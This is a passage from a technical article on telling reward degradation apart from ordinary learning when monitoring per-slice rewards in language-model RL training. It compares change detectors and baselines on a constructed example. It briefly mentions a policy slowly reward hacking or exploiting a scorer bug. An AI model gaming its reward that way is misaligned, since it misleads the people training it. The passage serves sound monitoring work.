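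ADWIN is less suited to slow changes because it compares the averages of neighbouring parts of its window, and a gradual fall leaves those averages similar. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) analyses ADWIN on streams whose mean drifts by at most b per step. With δ set very small, the window is unlikely to shrink before its length reaches the order of b^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. By that scaling, if the drift is eight times slower, the window grows about four times as long before ADWIN starts to cut it.

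### DDM, EWMA charts and Bayesian detection

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) works on a sequence of correct and incorrect predictions. With rewards of 0 or 1, a failed rollout can count as an incorrect prediction. After i outcomes, DDM computes the share of failures p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i), and stores their values as p_min and s_min when p + s is at its lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm at p_min + 3s_min. Gama and colleagues describe the warning as a sign that more examples are needed to confirm a drift. DDM has two weaknesses on a slice like A. It averages over all outcomes since it started, so recent failures have less effect as the history grows. Its formula for s also assumes independent outcomes. After 300 steps with 64 rollouts each, s is about 0.0035, while the actual standard error, based on the spread of the step means,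 is about 0.0075, so three of DDM's standard deviations equal less than one and a half actual standard errors. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) notes that DDM failed on slow, gradual drifts and that a successor, EDDM, tracks the number of samples between errors to deal with them.

An EWMA chart tracks an exponentially weighted moving average, Z_t = (1 − λ)Z_(t−1) + λx_t, which gives older values progressively less weight. After the first few steps, Z has a standard deviation of σ√(λ/(2 − λ)). To detect falls, the chart raises an alarm when Z drops more than L of these standard deviations below m₀. With the textbook chapter's settings of λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, slice A's limit would be about 0.47. The new mean of 0.50 is above that limit, so Z would settle just above it and the chart would raise an alarm only if noise took Z below the limit.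 A smaller λ averages over more steps and suits smaller falls. The chart can still be as fast as CUSUM for larger shifts. For a shift of one standard deviation, the textbook chapter gives an average delay of 10.36 observations for this EWMA chart and 10.38 for a CUSUM with the same average run length of 465. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, adapted the chart to error rates with an unknown starting level. They estimate that level with a running mean, as Page-Hinkley does, and adjust L as the estimate changes to keep the rate of false alarms constant. They found λ = 0.2 suitable across a range of problems.

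That adjustment addresses a weakness Ross and colleagues saw in most drift detectors of the time, which offered no way to control false alarms. If a detector produces a false alarm about every 100 observations and finds five changes in 500 observations, all five may be false. Tosi and Theobald, who propose a newer window-based detector called OPTWIN, report that leading detectors still have high false-positive rates.

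Bayesian online change-point detection estimates how long ago the last change happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, call this time the run length, and their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length. For each one, it computes how probable a new value is given the data from that run. Each run then either grows by one step or ends, and the probability that it ends is called the hazard. With a hazard of 1/250, the prior odds against a change at any given step are 249 to 1. In the constructed example, a typical step after the drop multiplies the odds in favour of the change by about 1.34, so it would take about 19 steps to make them even if the algorithm already knew the new mean. In practice it has to learn that mean from the same data. The algorithm outputs only probabilities, so the user has to add an alarm rule. The probability that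 the run length is zero can't trigger the alarm, because with a constant hazard the formulas make it equal to the hazard at every step, whatever the data are. A workable rule would use the total probability of short runs, say below 20 steps, and also require that the estimated mean has fallen. The number of run lengths to store grows by one a step, but Adams and MacKay suggest discarding those with negligible probability. The method assumes independent values with fixed parameters between changes. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies it directly to rewards, for a learner that chooses among options whose average payoffs can change suddenly.

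### Choosing between them

Memory hardly matters for a slice with one mean per step, since the full history is only a few hundred numbers. In practice, the tests differ in what the user has to know beforehand and in the kind of change each is suited to detect.

| Detector | Input | Memory | Tuning parameters | Change it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Step means and a known normal mean m₀ | One number | k, h | A sudden, lasting fall of about 2k or more |
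| Page-Hinkley | Step means | Running mean, step count, cumulative deviation and its maximum | k, h | The same kind of fall, after a long stable history |
| ADWIN | Independent values in a known range | Grows with the logarithm of the window length in the efficient version | δ | A large change in either direction, with plenty of data on both sides |
| DDM | Success or failure of each rollout | Outcome count, current failure rate and values at its minimum | Warning and alarm multipliers, usually 2 and 3 | A sudden rise in failures, before the history gets very long |
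| EWMA chart | Step means or single outcomes, with m₀ known or estimated | The weighted average, plus a running mean and count if m₀ is unknown | λ, L | A small or moderate lasting shift |
| Bayesian online detection | Values and a probability model for them | One entry per possible run length, fewer with pruning | Hazard, prior, pruning cutoff, alarm rule | Repeated sudden changes with stable stretches between them |

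## Why do these detectors misfire while the policy is still learning?

CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN all treat a constant mean as normal, but the mean changes while a policy is learning. In the constructed example, if slice A climbs from 0.30 to 0.60 at a steady 0.001 per step, the climb will probably make all three detectors miss the drop to 0.50. Any version that also tests for rises will raise alarms about the learning itself.

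### A baseline from the start of training

A CUSUM for falls misses the drop in slice A if its normal mean m₀ is set to the obvious choice, the slice's starting level of 0.30. Slice A still averages 0.50 after the drop, so the statistic adds 0.30 − 0.50 − 0.05 = −0.25 a step on average and stays close to zero. It wouldn't trend upward even if slice A lost everything it had learned and returned to 0.30. The drop makes the statistic climb only if m₀ is above 0.55, a level slice A reaches at step 250, so m₀ has to be set after that step.

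A CUSUM for rises has the opposite problem. With the same m₀ and k, its average increment turns positive at step 50, and without noise it would reach the threshold of 1.20 at about step 100. The alarm is statistically correct because the mean has risen by then, but it gives an engineer nothing to act on.

One response is to reset the baseline after each alarm, which is common practice in work on concept drift. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) describes this for decision trees that learn from a stream. When a detector finds a change, the software cuts away the affected part of the tree and regrows it on new data. This suits a tree because it only has to predict what comes next, whereas a monitor for degradation has to keep a record of the slice's earlier performance.

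If a team raised slice A's baseline, m₀, to the current level at every alarm, the alarms would come at about steps 100, 200 and 300. The baseline would be 0.50 for most of the last hundred steps before the drop. If the third alarm came slightly late, the slice's reward would drop exactly to that baseline, and the CUSUM for falls would register no shortfall.

### A running mean that lags

Page-Hinkley updates its baseline at every step, but that baseline is a running mean that weights all steps equally, so on a steady climb it rises half as fast as the stream. At step 300, slice A is at 0.60 and its running mean is at 0.45. With a tolerance of 0.05, the slice would have to fall by more than 0.20, to below 0.40, before the statistic started moving toward an alarm. It falls by only 0.10, to 0.50. The running mean then rises slowly toward 0.50 without passing it, so only noise could produce an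 alarm.

Slice A would have to fall by 0.25, to 0.35, to be as easy to detect as a fall of 0.10 from a flat history. A plateau before the fall helps, but slowly, because slice A would have to stay at 0.60 for another 600 steps before a drop of 0.10 began to push the statistic in the right direction.

DDM, which tracks the share of failed rollouts since the start, has the same weakness. That share is 0.55 at step 300. The failure rate after the drop is 0.50, so the overall share keeps falling and DDM registers an improvement.

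### A window that forgets

Bifet and Gavaldà designed ADWIN for learning from changing data, where discarding old data is an advantage. But when reward is rising, ADWIN flags the improvement as drift and discards the older data, even if the monitor ignores the alarm.

ADWIN's behavior on slice A depends on its input. With step means, it is too insensitive to react to the climb within 300 steps, so it keeps the whole history. That history averages 0.45, so the new level of 0.50 looks like a further rise.

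Ignoring noise, ADWIN run on individual rewards with the variance-based bound and δ = 0.002 makes its first cut at about step 130. If it then discards one old step for each new one, its window at step 300 averages about 0.535. The drop to 0.50 is only about 0.035 below that average, and the cut bound stays slightly above this difference however many later steps arrive, so ADWIN misses the drop. But if an earlier cut had removed more, leaving only the last 80 steps, the window would average 0.56 and ADWIN would detect the drop after about 80 more steps. Detection therefore depends partly on how much history ADWIN discarded while the policy was improving.

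A baseline that follows the stream closely avoids the lag but can hide a slow decline. Suppose the baseline is the mean of the last 50 steps, and slice A loses 0.0005 a step for 200 steps. The slice ends up 0.10 lower, but the baseline is never more than about 0.013 above the current level, well within the 0.05 tolerance. *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) describes the same effect in methods that estimate the normal model while they look for changes. These methods include the early part of a gradual change in their estimate of what is normal, which delays or prevents detection.

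### Control charts under a steady trend

Quality-control statisticians have studied trends for decades, but they usually treat the trend as the fault to be detected. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, noted that the behaviour of control charts and cusums after a sudden shift was well documented, but that many real faults develop gradually. Bissell therefore evaluated how long some well-known procedures take to raise an alarm when the mean changes linearly. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared a wider set of charts, including EWMA charts.

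Such results show how soon ordinary learning in a training run sets off an alarm. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces figures that F. F. Gan published in 1992 for a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8, both in standard deviations. The middle column below gives the slopes in slice A's units, using its standard deviation of 0.13.

| Slope, in standard deviations per observation | Same slope on slice A, in reward per step | Average observations to an alarm |
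|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000013 | 475 |
| 0.001 | 0.00013 | 187 |
| 0.005 | 0.00065 | 76.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | 52.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 15.0 |

Slice A climbs by 0.001 a step, which is between the slopes in the third and fourth rows, so a CUSUM for rises with these settings would raise an alarm after 52 to 76 steps on average. Even a slope one hundredth of the fourth row's triggers an alarm within 475 observations, and many training runs have more steps than that.

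The same figures apply to a gradual decline from a known, stable level. A slice that lost 0.00065 a step would trigger an alarm after about 76 steps, having lost about 0.05. CUSUM can therefore detect slow declines reasonably well if it is given the right level to measure them from.

Charts designed for trends don't remove this requirement. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared five schemes and found that a likelihood-ratio chart built for linear trends did best overall when false alarms were very rare. *A Double EWMA Control Chart for the Individuals* (Abreu and Schaffer, 2017) proposed charts that forecast the level and slope of a stream. In its simulations, these charts often had only a small advantage over an ordinary EWMA chart. With a smoothing weight of 0.1 and a slope of 0.1 standard deviations per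 observation, the forecasting chart took 12.70 observations on average to raise an alarm and the ordinary one took 12.85. More importantly, the design treats a slope of zero as normal, so a chart that is better at detecting trends will raise an alarm sooner when the policy learns.

Glock, Sobieczky and colleagues (2023) study wear in machine parts, which is closer to the training case. A new part wears quickly at first and then more slowly, much as reward often climbs quickly and then levels off. They found that conventional detectors tend to mistake such curves for change points. They define a trend as a change that a model can learn and predict from past data, and a change point as a change that the model can't predict. By these definitions, slice A's climb is a trend and its drop is a change point, but only if a model has predicted the climb.

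### A rule that watches for steady movement

The documentation of rlwatch, a monitoring tool for reinforcement learning, describes a much simpler rule in *Reward mean drift*. The tool skips the first 50 steps, when reward is expected to climb, then warns if mean reward has moved in the same direction for 50 steps in a row and by more than 0.1 in total. According to the documentation, such movement may be slow reward hacking or legitimate learning, and "The detector can't tell the difference." The rule therefore never gives more than a warning, and the user has to read the policy's outputs. The documentation recommends switching the rule off if the reward is designed to keep rising.

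On a noise-free version of slice A, the rule would warn about learning just after step 150, then miss the drop, because the drop is a single downward step followed by a flat line. On the actual stream, it would almost certainly never warn. With independent noise of this size, the next step mean is about as likely to be lower as higher, so fifty rises in a row are practically impossible. Heavy smoothing wouldn't fix this, since even a 100-step moving average of the climb would rise at only about 71% of steps.

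Fitting a line is less sensitive to noise. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) gives code that logs the slope of a line fitted to up to 100 recent reward values. On slice A, the expected slope would go from +0.001 before the drop to about −0.001 fifty steps after it, then rise to zero once the window held only steps after the drop. The standard error of that slope is about 0.00045, so the reversal would often be visible. But the code has no model of expected learning, so a slope near zero could mean a healthy plateau or a slice whose reward fell 100 steps ago and stayed down.

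### Noise that changes during the run

Even with the trend removed, the remaining noise would break the usual assumption that steps are independent. Successive steps share nearly the same policy, so an update that hurts slice A can lower its reward for several steps before later updates repair it. Some training systems add further dependence. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a maths model for Chinese schools, describes saving surplus rollouts from one batch and using them in the next, so logged rewards would mix the output of two successive policies.

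Dependence between steps matters because CUSUM adds up many steps, and errors in the same direction accumulate. Suppose slice A is flat at 0.60, neighbouring step means have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. The variance of a long sum is then three times as large as with independent steps. The average run length is the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed. For the CUSUM with k = 0.05 and h = 1.20, a standard approximation gives an average run length of roughly 10,000 steps with independent noise and roughly 100 with this correlation. The individual step means have the same spread in both cases, so checking only their spread wouldn't reveal the problem.

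The amount of noise also depends on the mean. A reward of 0 or 1 with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). The standard deviation of a single reward changes little in slice A, from 0.46 at p = 0.30 to 0.49 at p = 0.60. But in a slice that starts at p = 0.02 and reaches 0.30, it rises from 0.14 to 0.46. A threshold based on the early noise would be far too low by then.

Planned changes to training can alter both the slope and the level of the mean reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training reasoning models, increases the learning rate gradually over the first 20 rollout steps, so early rewards are a poor guide to how fast the policy will learn later. A curriculum, which changes the difficulty of the prompts during training, can cause the same drop in mean reward as a policy that is getting worse. Suppose half of slice A's prompts in the constructed example have a success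 rate of 0.80 and the other half 0.40. If the curriculum raises the share of harder prompts to three quarters at step 301, the mean drops from 0.60 to 0.50 even though the policy is no worse on any prompt.

### How a filter can hide a collapse

*Olmo 3* filters out prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward. Such a filter can make a slice look worse as the policy masters it, and can also make a collapsing slice look better. *DAPO* uses a version called dynamic sampling, with batches of 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt.

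*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the term "silent groups" for the groups that such a filter removes. With n rollouts that succeed independently at rate p, the probability of a silent group is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of being filtered out is large when p is near 0 or 1, so a slice that falls to p = 0 disappears from the filtered log. Its rewards stop arriving without a single low value, and a CUSUM that updates only when a new value arrives stays at its last value.

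A partial collapse can be even more misleading. Suppose the policy stops solving any prompts in the harder half of slice A, where the two halves started at 0.80 and 0.40 with 8 rollouts per prompt. The true mean falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The filter removes every prompt in the collapsed half, so the mean logged reward rises from about 0.57 to 0.76. A detector that tests for falls would move further from an alarm.

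If the success rate on the harder prompts falls only to 0.02, a few groups still pass the filter. Each of these contains at least one success, so their logged mean would be about 0.13, more than six times the true rate. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes a related objection, arguing that dynamic sampling biases training toward a narrow band of medium difficulty.

The filter may also slow the slice's recovery. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), dynamic sampling greatly amplifies the penalty on wrong answers when success is rare, but leaves the reward for correct ones almost unchanged. The policy then learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it gave, with little extra reinforcement of the rare correct ones.

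Some descriptions of dynamic sampling differ on what the trainer does when every response to a prompt gets the same result, which affects whether a failing slice stays in the log. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a trainer that keeps generating responses to the same prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. The expected number of responses is then 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is about 3 at p = 0.60 and 50 at p = 0.02. A failing slice would therefore stay in the log as long as it had some successes, but it would need many more responses per prompt. In the algorithm printed in *DAPO*, the trainer moves on to new prompts instead, and the failing ones drop out.

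Filtering also means that one step can include several rounds of sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that reported steps usually count policy updates, while the number of sampling rounds can be about five times as high. At that ratio, a detection delay of 40 steps would cover 200 sampling rounds. The trainer in *DAPO* scores every rollout before filtering, so the rewards missing from the log were computed in each of those rounds.

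## What should a slice be compared with to separate degradation from learning?

To separate degradation from learning, a detector has to compare a slice with the level it would have reached by now if nothing had gone wrong. CUSUM can use a moving level of this kind in place of its constant m₀:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + m_t − x_t − k)

x_t is the slice's mean reward at step t, and m_t is the relative baseline. Nobody can observe m_t, so the monitor has to estimate it, for example from the other slices, the slice's own history or an earlier run. Each estimate fails in different circumstances. The numbers for slice A below come from the constructed example, with k = 0.05 and a threshold of 1.20 as before.

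### The other slices

The cheapest relative baseline uses rewards that the run already logs. If R_t is the mean reward of all the other slices, the comparison is

D_t = (x_t − R_t) − (x̄₀ − R̄₀)

where x̄₀ and R̄₀ are averages over an earlier reference period. Economists call this difference-in-differences and use it to estimate, for example, what a new law did to the regions that adopted it. Anything that moves all slices by the same amount cancels, including shared learning and a judge that becomes equally strict everywhere. A negative D means that the slice has lost ground.

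In the constructed example, suppose the other slices climb from 0.40 to 0.70 over the first 300 steps and reach 0.72 by step 320. Slice A stays 0.10 behind them during the climb, so D stays near zero. After the drop, D falls to −0.10, then to −0.12 as the others keep improving. Ignoring noise, CUSUM raises an alarm after about 20 steps.

Subtracting the mean reward of the other slices from that of slice A adds little noise, because the other slices have 152 prompts per step and slice A has only 8. If all prompts are equally noisy and independent, the variance of the difference is 1 + 8/152 times that of slice A's mean alone, an increase of about 5%. The standard deviation rises from 0.130 to 0.133. Comparing slice A with one similar slice of the same size might be fairer, but it would double the variance.

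The choice of reference period matters more. With a 50-step period, the estimate of the earlier difference has a standard error of about 0.019, and the same error enters every later increment. A longer period reduces this error, but a longer or later period is more likely to include the start of a decline.

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, which Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) define in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* as the condition that both groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the event under study. For slices, this means slice A would have gained as much reward as the others if it had not degraded.

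Parallel trends can't hold for long when rewards have a ceiling. *Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* (2024) describes the problem for shares that only grow, such as the share of people who have left unemployment. The gap between two groups tends to shrink as both approach 100%, and the standard method wrongly counts the shrinking as an effect. Success rates can also fall, but they have the same ceiling. Suppose a slice starts at 0.80 while the others climb from 0.40 to 0.80. Parallel trends would require the slice to reach 1.20. If it reached 0.96, D would be −0.24, and the monitor would report a large loss on a slice that the policy had almost mastered.

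Measuring gains on a logit scale fixes this case. The logit of a success rate p is log(p / (1 − p)), the log of the odds of success, and it has no upper limit. The others rose from 0.40 to 0.80, a gain of 1.79 in logits. The same gain takes a slice from 0.80 to exactly the 0.96 in the example, so the comparison no longer shows a false loss.

But the logit scale is an assumption too. If the other slices rise from 0.70 to 0.85, a slice that started at 0.30 should reach 0.45 under parallel trends in reward and 0.51 under parallel trends in logits. The difference exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the choice of scale could decide whether the detector drifts toward an alarm. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) treats such a gap as bias from choosing the wrong scale. Roth and Sant'Anna prove that parallel trends holds on every increasing scale essentially only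 when the population is a mix of people assigned to the groups as if at random and people whose distribution of outcomes stays the same over time. Slices fit neither condition well, because developers define them by how they differ and train the policy to change their rewards.

Both scales happen to give nearly the same answer for slice A, because its climb from 0.30 to 0.60 and the others' climb from 0.40 to 0.70 are mirror images around 0.50.

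If every rollout on a step fails, the logit of the success rate is minus infinity. A monitor can avoid this by taking the logit of only the other slices' mean, adding the earlier difference in logits, and converting the sum back to a success rate. The result, m_t, is between 0 and 1 and can be compared with the slice's raw reward.

No change of scale corrects for slices that learn at different speeds. If slice A gained 0.001 a step and the others gained 0.0015, D would fall by 0.0005 a step and CUSUM would raise a false alarm after about 170 steps. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) discusses checking whether the trends were parallel before the event. For a training run, this means plotting D over the steps before the alarm. Parallel trends over those steps are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that both slices would have levelled off together.

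The other slices are part of the same run, so the same updates affect them. If an update improves them but makes slice A worse, D overstates slice A's loss. If the whole policy collapses, reward falls in every slice and D can stay near zero.

### A forecast from the slice's own curve

A second option is to fit a curve to the slice's past rewards, use it to forecast the next ones, and run the detector on the forecast errors. This needs no other slices, so it also works when the whole policy gets worse. Glock and colleagues built a detector for machine wear that applies CUSUM to forecast errors, and tried it with two forecasting models, a neural network and a linear time-series model. Their detector found changes faster than several established methods when few false alarms were allowed. But their forecasting model needs training data with enough earlier wearing-in periods to learn the pattern,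 and a slice goes through its learning curve only once per run.

With only one curve, the monitor has to assume the curve's shape. A straight line fitted to slice A's first 300 steps forecasts 0.62 at step 320, and CUSUM on the errors raises an alarm about 20 steps after the drop. However, the line also forecasts a perfect score at step 700. If slice A had levelled off at 0.60 without degrading, the detector would have raised a false alarm about 100 steps later. A curve that flattens, such as m_t = c − b·exp(−t/τ), is more realistic. Its final level c matters most, but a slice that is still climbing steadily gives almost no information about c.

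Refitting the curve as new rewards arrive corrects a bad early forecast, but it also fits the curve to the decline that the monitor should detect. Suppose the monitor refits a straight line to the last 50 steps at every step, and slice A's reward falls by 0.0005 a step for 200 steps. The line soon slopes down with the reward, so the forecast error never exceeds about 0.004 on average, and the reward ends 0.10 lower without an alarm. Even the sudden drop at step 300 would be hard to detect, because the refitted line adjusts so quickly that the CUSUM statistic peaks at about 0.2, ignoring noise.

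Surgeons' performance charts have the same problem. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* describes a chart for heart surgery that updates its estimates of patients' survival to reflect recent performance. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) notes that such updating helps if the first estimate was poor, but may let small, gradual changes go undetected.

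One compromise is to freeze the fit for a long stretch, perhaps 100 steps, and refit only on data that someone has already judged healthy. A short fitting window is a bad idea in any case, because it gives a noisy estimate of the slope. On slice A, the slope of a line fitted to 50 steps has a standard error of about 0.0013, which is larger than the true slope of 0.001.

### The best level so far

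The monitor can avoid forecasting by comparing the slice with the highest level it has held for some time:

m_t = the highest average over any w consecutive steps up to step t

Comparing a slice with a level it has already reached assumes only that a healthy slice doesn't stay below that level. A plateau causes no alarm, however early it comes. But the baseline never includes further growth, so the test misses a slice that stops learning too soon.

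The maximum of several noisy averages also tends to overestimate the true level. For w = 25, an average of slice A's step means has a standard deviation of 0.026. If the slice were flat for 300 steps, the highest of its 12 separate 25-step averages would be about 0.042 above the true level on average, and including overlapping windows would raise it further. An excess of 0.042 cancels most of the k = 0.05 that CUSUM subtracts at each step to stay near zero. By the usual approximation, the average run length would fall from roughly 10,000 steps to about 170.

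On a climbing slice, the bias is smaller because only the latest windows are candidates for the maximum. The average over the last 25 steps also lags behind the climb by about 0.012. For slice A at step 300, these two errors roughly cancel, leaving a baseline near 0.60 and a delay of about 24 steps.

Splitting the data removes the bias that comes from picking the best window. The monitor can find that window using half of the prompts in each step, then estimate its level from the other half. Noise that made the window look good in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, but each half is noisier than the full set.

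A high-water mark can also reflect conditions that no longer hold. If a curriculum introduces harder prompts at step 301, slice A may never return to 0.60, and the alarms will continue until someone resets the mark.

### An older copy of the policy

Harder prompts are much less of a problem if an older copy of the policy answers the same ones. The comparison is

D_t = mean over the step's prompts of (reward of the current policy − reward of the older copy)

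If the same scorer marks responses from the current model and the older copy, changes in the prompts or the scorer largely cancel out. This baseline doesn't require parallel trends between slices, but it needs new rollouts from the older copy. Covering slice A alone would add 5% to the run's rollouts, and covering all slices would double them.

Pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, provides a precedent. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) wanted to find out which domains a small model still had room to learn. The model's raw loss is a poor guide because some text is unpredictable for any model. They therefore trained a reference model first and measured excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same examples. They used excess loss to choose a data mixture for a larger model, whose accuracy improved less when they used either term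 of the difference alone. This result supports the idea of subtracting difficulty, but the experiment measured the quality of the final model, not detection delays.

They also found that the choice of reference affects the result, which matters even more for a monitor. If the older copy is slice A's starting policy, the difference is +0.30 before the drop and +0.20 after it, so the policy still looks better than the reference. *ProMix* (2026), which applies excess loss to robot training data, notes that excess loss can become negative once a model outperforms its reference. *DoReMi* sets negative values to zero for each token, the unit of text that the model predicts. A monitor that did the same with slice A would miss the drop entirely, because the drop only reduces the policy's lead over the reference.

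Using the checkpoint from step 300 as the reference reveals the decline in slice A, with the difference falling from zero to −0.10. But nobody knows in advance that step 300 will be the peak. Replacing the reference every 50 steps would hide the slow decline again, because slice A would lose only 0.025 against each new reference. The reference should therefore move forward only after someone has checked that the newer checkpoint is at least as good on the slice.

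The comparison can also be much less noisy than the raw reward. In the constructed example, differences in prompt difficulty account for almost nine tenths of the variance of slice A's step mean. If the same prompts are equally hard for the older copy, those differences cancel, and the standard deviation falls from 0.13 to about 0.06 even though the copy adds noise. The detector could then use a threshold of about 0.28 for the same average run length and detect the drop in about six steps. Some prompts would be harder for one real checkpoint than for the other, so the actual gain would be smaller.

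### Adjusting for prompt difficulty

If extra rollouts take too much compute, a model of prompt difficulty can partly replace them. The best-developed method comes from surgery, where a hospital that accepts sicker patients will have more deaths even if its surgeons are excellent. Steiner and colleagues adjusted the CUSUM increments for each patient's risk of death, as estimated before the operation.

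The same formula works for rollouts that succeed or fail. Let q be the predicted probability of failure on a prompt, and let R be the factor by which degradation would multiply the odds of failure. Each rollout adds

W = log( R / (1 − q + Rq) ) if it fails

W = log( 1 / (1 − q + Rq) ) if it succeeds

These are ordinary log-likelihood ratios, except that the distributions differ from prompt to prompt. With R = 1.5, a failure on an easy prompt with q = 0.20 adds 0.31, while a failure on a hard one with q = 0.60 adds 0.14. A success subtracts 0.10 on the easy prompt and 0.26 on the hard one.

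This adjustment solves the curriculum problem from the previous section, where a larger share of hard prompts lowered slice A's mean although the policy was no worse on any of them. As long as the policy does as well on each prompt as before, the average increment is negative on both easy and hard prompts, so changing the mix can't make the statistic trend upward.

Steiner and colleagues tested the method on 6,994 heart operations at one centre. Trainee surgeons received simpler cases, and 2.5% of their patients died, compared with 6.6% overall. The unadjusted chart signalled that the trainees were doing unusually well and that deaths had increased among one experienced surgeon's patients. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment.

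The form of the adjustment also affected detection speed. The likelihood-based chart took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, while a simpler chart that adds up observed minus expected deaths took 485, with both charts set to the same average run length of about 9,600 patients. Woodall and Steiner also found in simulations, reported in *Debate*, that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performs better than the variable life-adjusted display, a widely used chart of surgical outcomes.

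Steiner and colleagues warn that a risk model can leave out factors that matter. For rollouts, these might include a longer prompt format or a new tool that sometimes times out. The risk estimates also go out of date as performance improves, which makes the chart for worse outcomes less sensitive. Outdated estimates are a much bigger problem in training than in a hospital. If the monitor estimates q from slice A's starting policy, the slice at 0.50 still fails far less often than predicted, so the monitor misses the drop. A better model would give each prompt a fixed difficulty and the slice a level that rises with learning, but the monitor would again need a prediction of that level.

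### Earlier runs of the same recipe

The baseline for a slice at step t is its average reward at that step in earlier runs with the same model, data and settings. This baseline reflects how the slice learns, including the quick start, the gradual levelling off and any planned change of prompts, without requiring a formula for the curve.

It is also the only baseline here that can separate a healthy plateau from one that comes too early, such as the low chat plateau Cai and colleagues found after maths training.

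Random variation between runs limits how precisely they can be compared. In *PAC*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models on several kinds of reasoning task and repeated each run with three random seeds. With their method, the standard deviation of the final validation score ranged from 0.010 to 0.044, depending on the benchmark. The spread in final scores gives only a rough idea of how far apart reward curves would be during training.

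Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.03 for slice A. A healthy new run's offset from the average of three earlier runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.035, and about 7% of healthy runs would fall more than 0.05 below that average. Averaging over many steps doesn't reduce the offset if it lasts for the whole run. With three runs, the estimate of 0.03 would itself be very uncertain, since the true value could plausibly be half as large or several times larger.

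One run may also learn faster than another, so the monitor can match runs by overall progress instead of by step. If the other slices now average 0.70, for example, the monitor compares slice A with its level in earlier runs when the other slices averaged 0.70. Slice A and the others don't need to follow parallel trends, because the earlier runs show how they move in relation to each other.

A team rarely repeats its largest run because of the cost, and the recipe usually changes between runs. Earlier runs can also contain the same fault. If slice A dropped at step 300 in every earlier run, the drop would count as normal. Glock and colleagues' definition has the same problem, since it counts whatever the model has learned to predict as a trend.

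### Slopes as signs of forgetting

Curriculum learning, which chooses what a model should practise next, uses a related signal. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) measured learning progress as the slope of a task's learning curve. A steep upward slope means that the model is improving quickly with practice. They took a negative slope as a sign that the model was unlearning the task, so their algorithms sample tasks by the absolute value of the slope, which also gives more practice to tasks that are getting worse. Using the absolute value improved almost all of their algorithms on the addition of decimal numbers.

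A slope compares a slice with its own recent past, so slice A's drop stops affecting the slope once the window has moved past it. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two other ways that absolute progress can mislead. Absolute progress can stay above zero on a task the model has almost mastered, and it is zero on a task the model can't yet start to learn. So a flat curve could also come from a slice that the policy hasn't started to learn.

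Newer curricula don't always treat a decline as a reason for more practice. Yu and colleagues give each task a score based on the size of the policy updates it produces, then adjust that score using the slope of the task's recent mean rewards. A negative slope lowers the task's priority. If slice A got worse under such a scheme, it could receive fewer prompts just when the monitor needed more. Yu and colleagues also found that slopes over short windows were unreliable on benchmarks where progress was slow.

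Some curriculum signals don't show whether a prompt is improving or getting worse. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that for rewards of 0 or 1, the mean absolute advantage, a common measure of how much a prompt can change the policy, equals 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a reward of 1. A dashboard that shows only this number would read 0.98 whether p had risen from 0.50 to 0.60 or fallen to 0.40.

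### No baseline works without an assumption

All these comparisons try to split the slice's reward into two parts that nobody measures separately:

x_t = m_t − d_t + noise

Here m_t is the reward that healthy learning would have produced and d_t is the loss from degradation. Adding the same amount to both leaves x_t unchanged. Slice A's reward of 0.50 at step 320 could therefore reflect a healthy level of 0.60 and a loss of 0.10, or 0.62 and 0.12. There may also have been no degradation, if the earlier 0.60 included reward for answers that exploited a scorer bug and the policy has stopped giving them. More rollouts would measure the 0.50 more precisely but would not help distinguish these explanations.

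Each baseline resolves the ambiguity by supplying a value for m_t. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, recommend making this kind of choice explicit by first stating the quantity of interest in causal terms, then the assumptions under which the available data can reveal it. They study a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by arranging a follow-up, fewer of those patients return, and the model's correct warnings look like mistakes. A curriculum that removes prompts once the policy masters them creates a similar loop, because the policy's success changes the data used to measure it.

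Assuming only that healthy learning never lowers the success rate on fixed prompts with a fixed scorer is enough to put limits on slice A's loss. The loss is at least 0.10, the slice's drop from its earlier level, and at most 0.50, because the reward can't exceed 1. Adding parallel trends narrows this range to a single value, 0.12 at step 320. For a slice that levels off too low, the weaker assumption gives a lower limit of zero, so it can't show that any loss occurred. It can also be wrong, since some of the falls that Cui and colleagues observed partly or fully reversed during later training.

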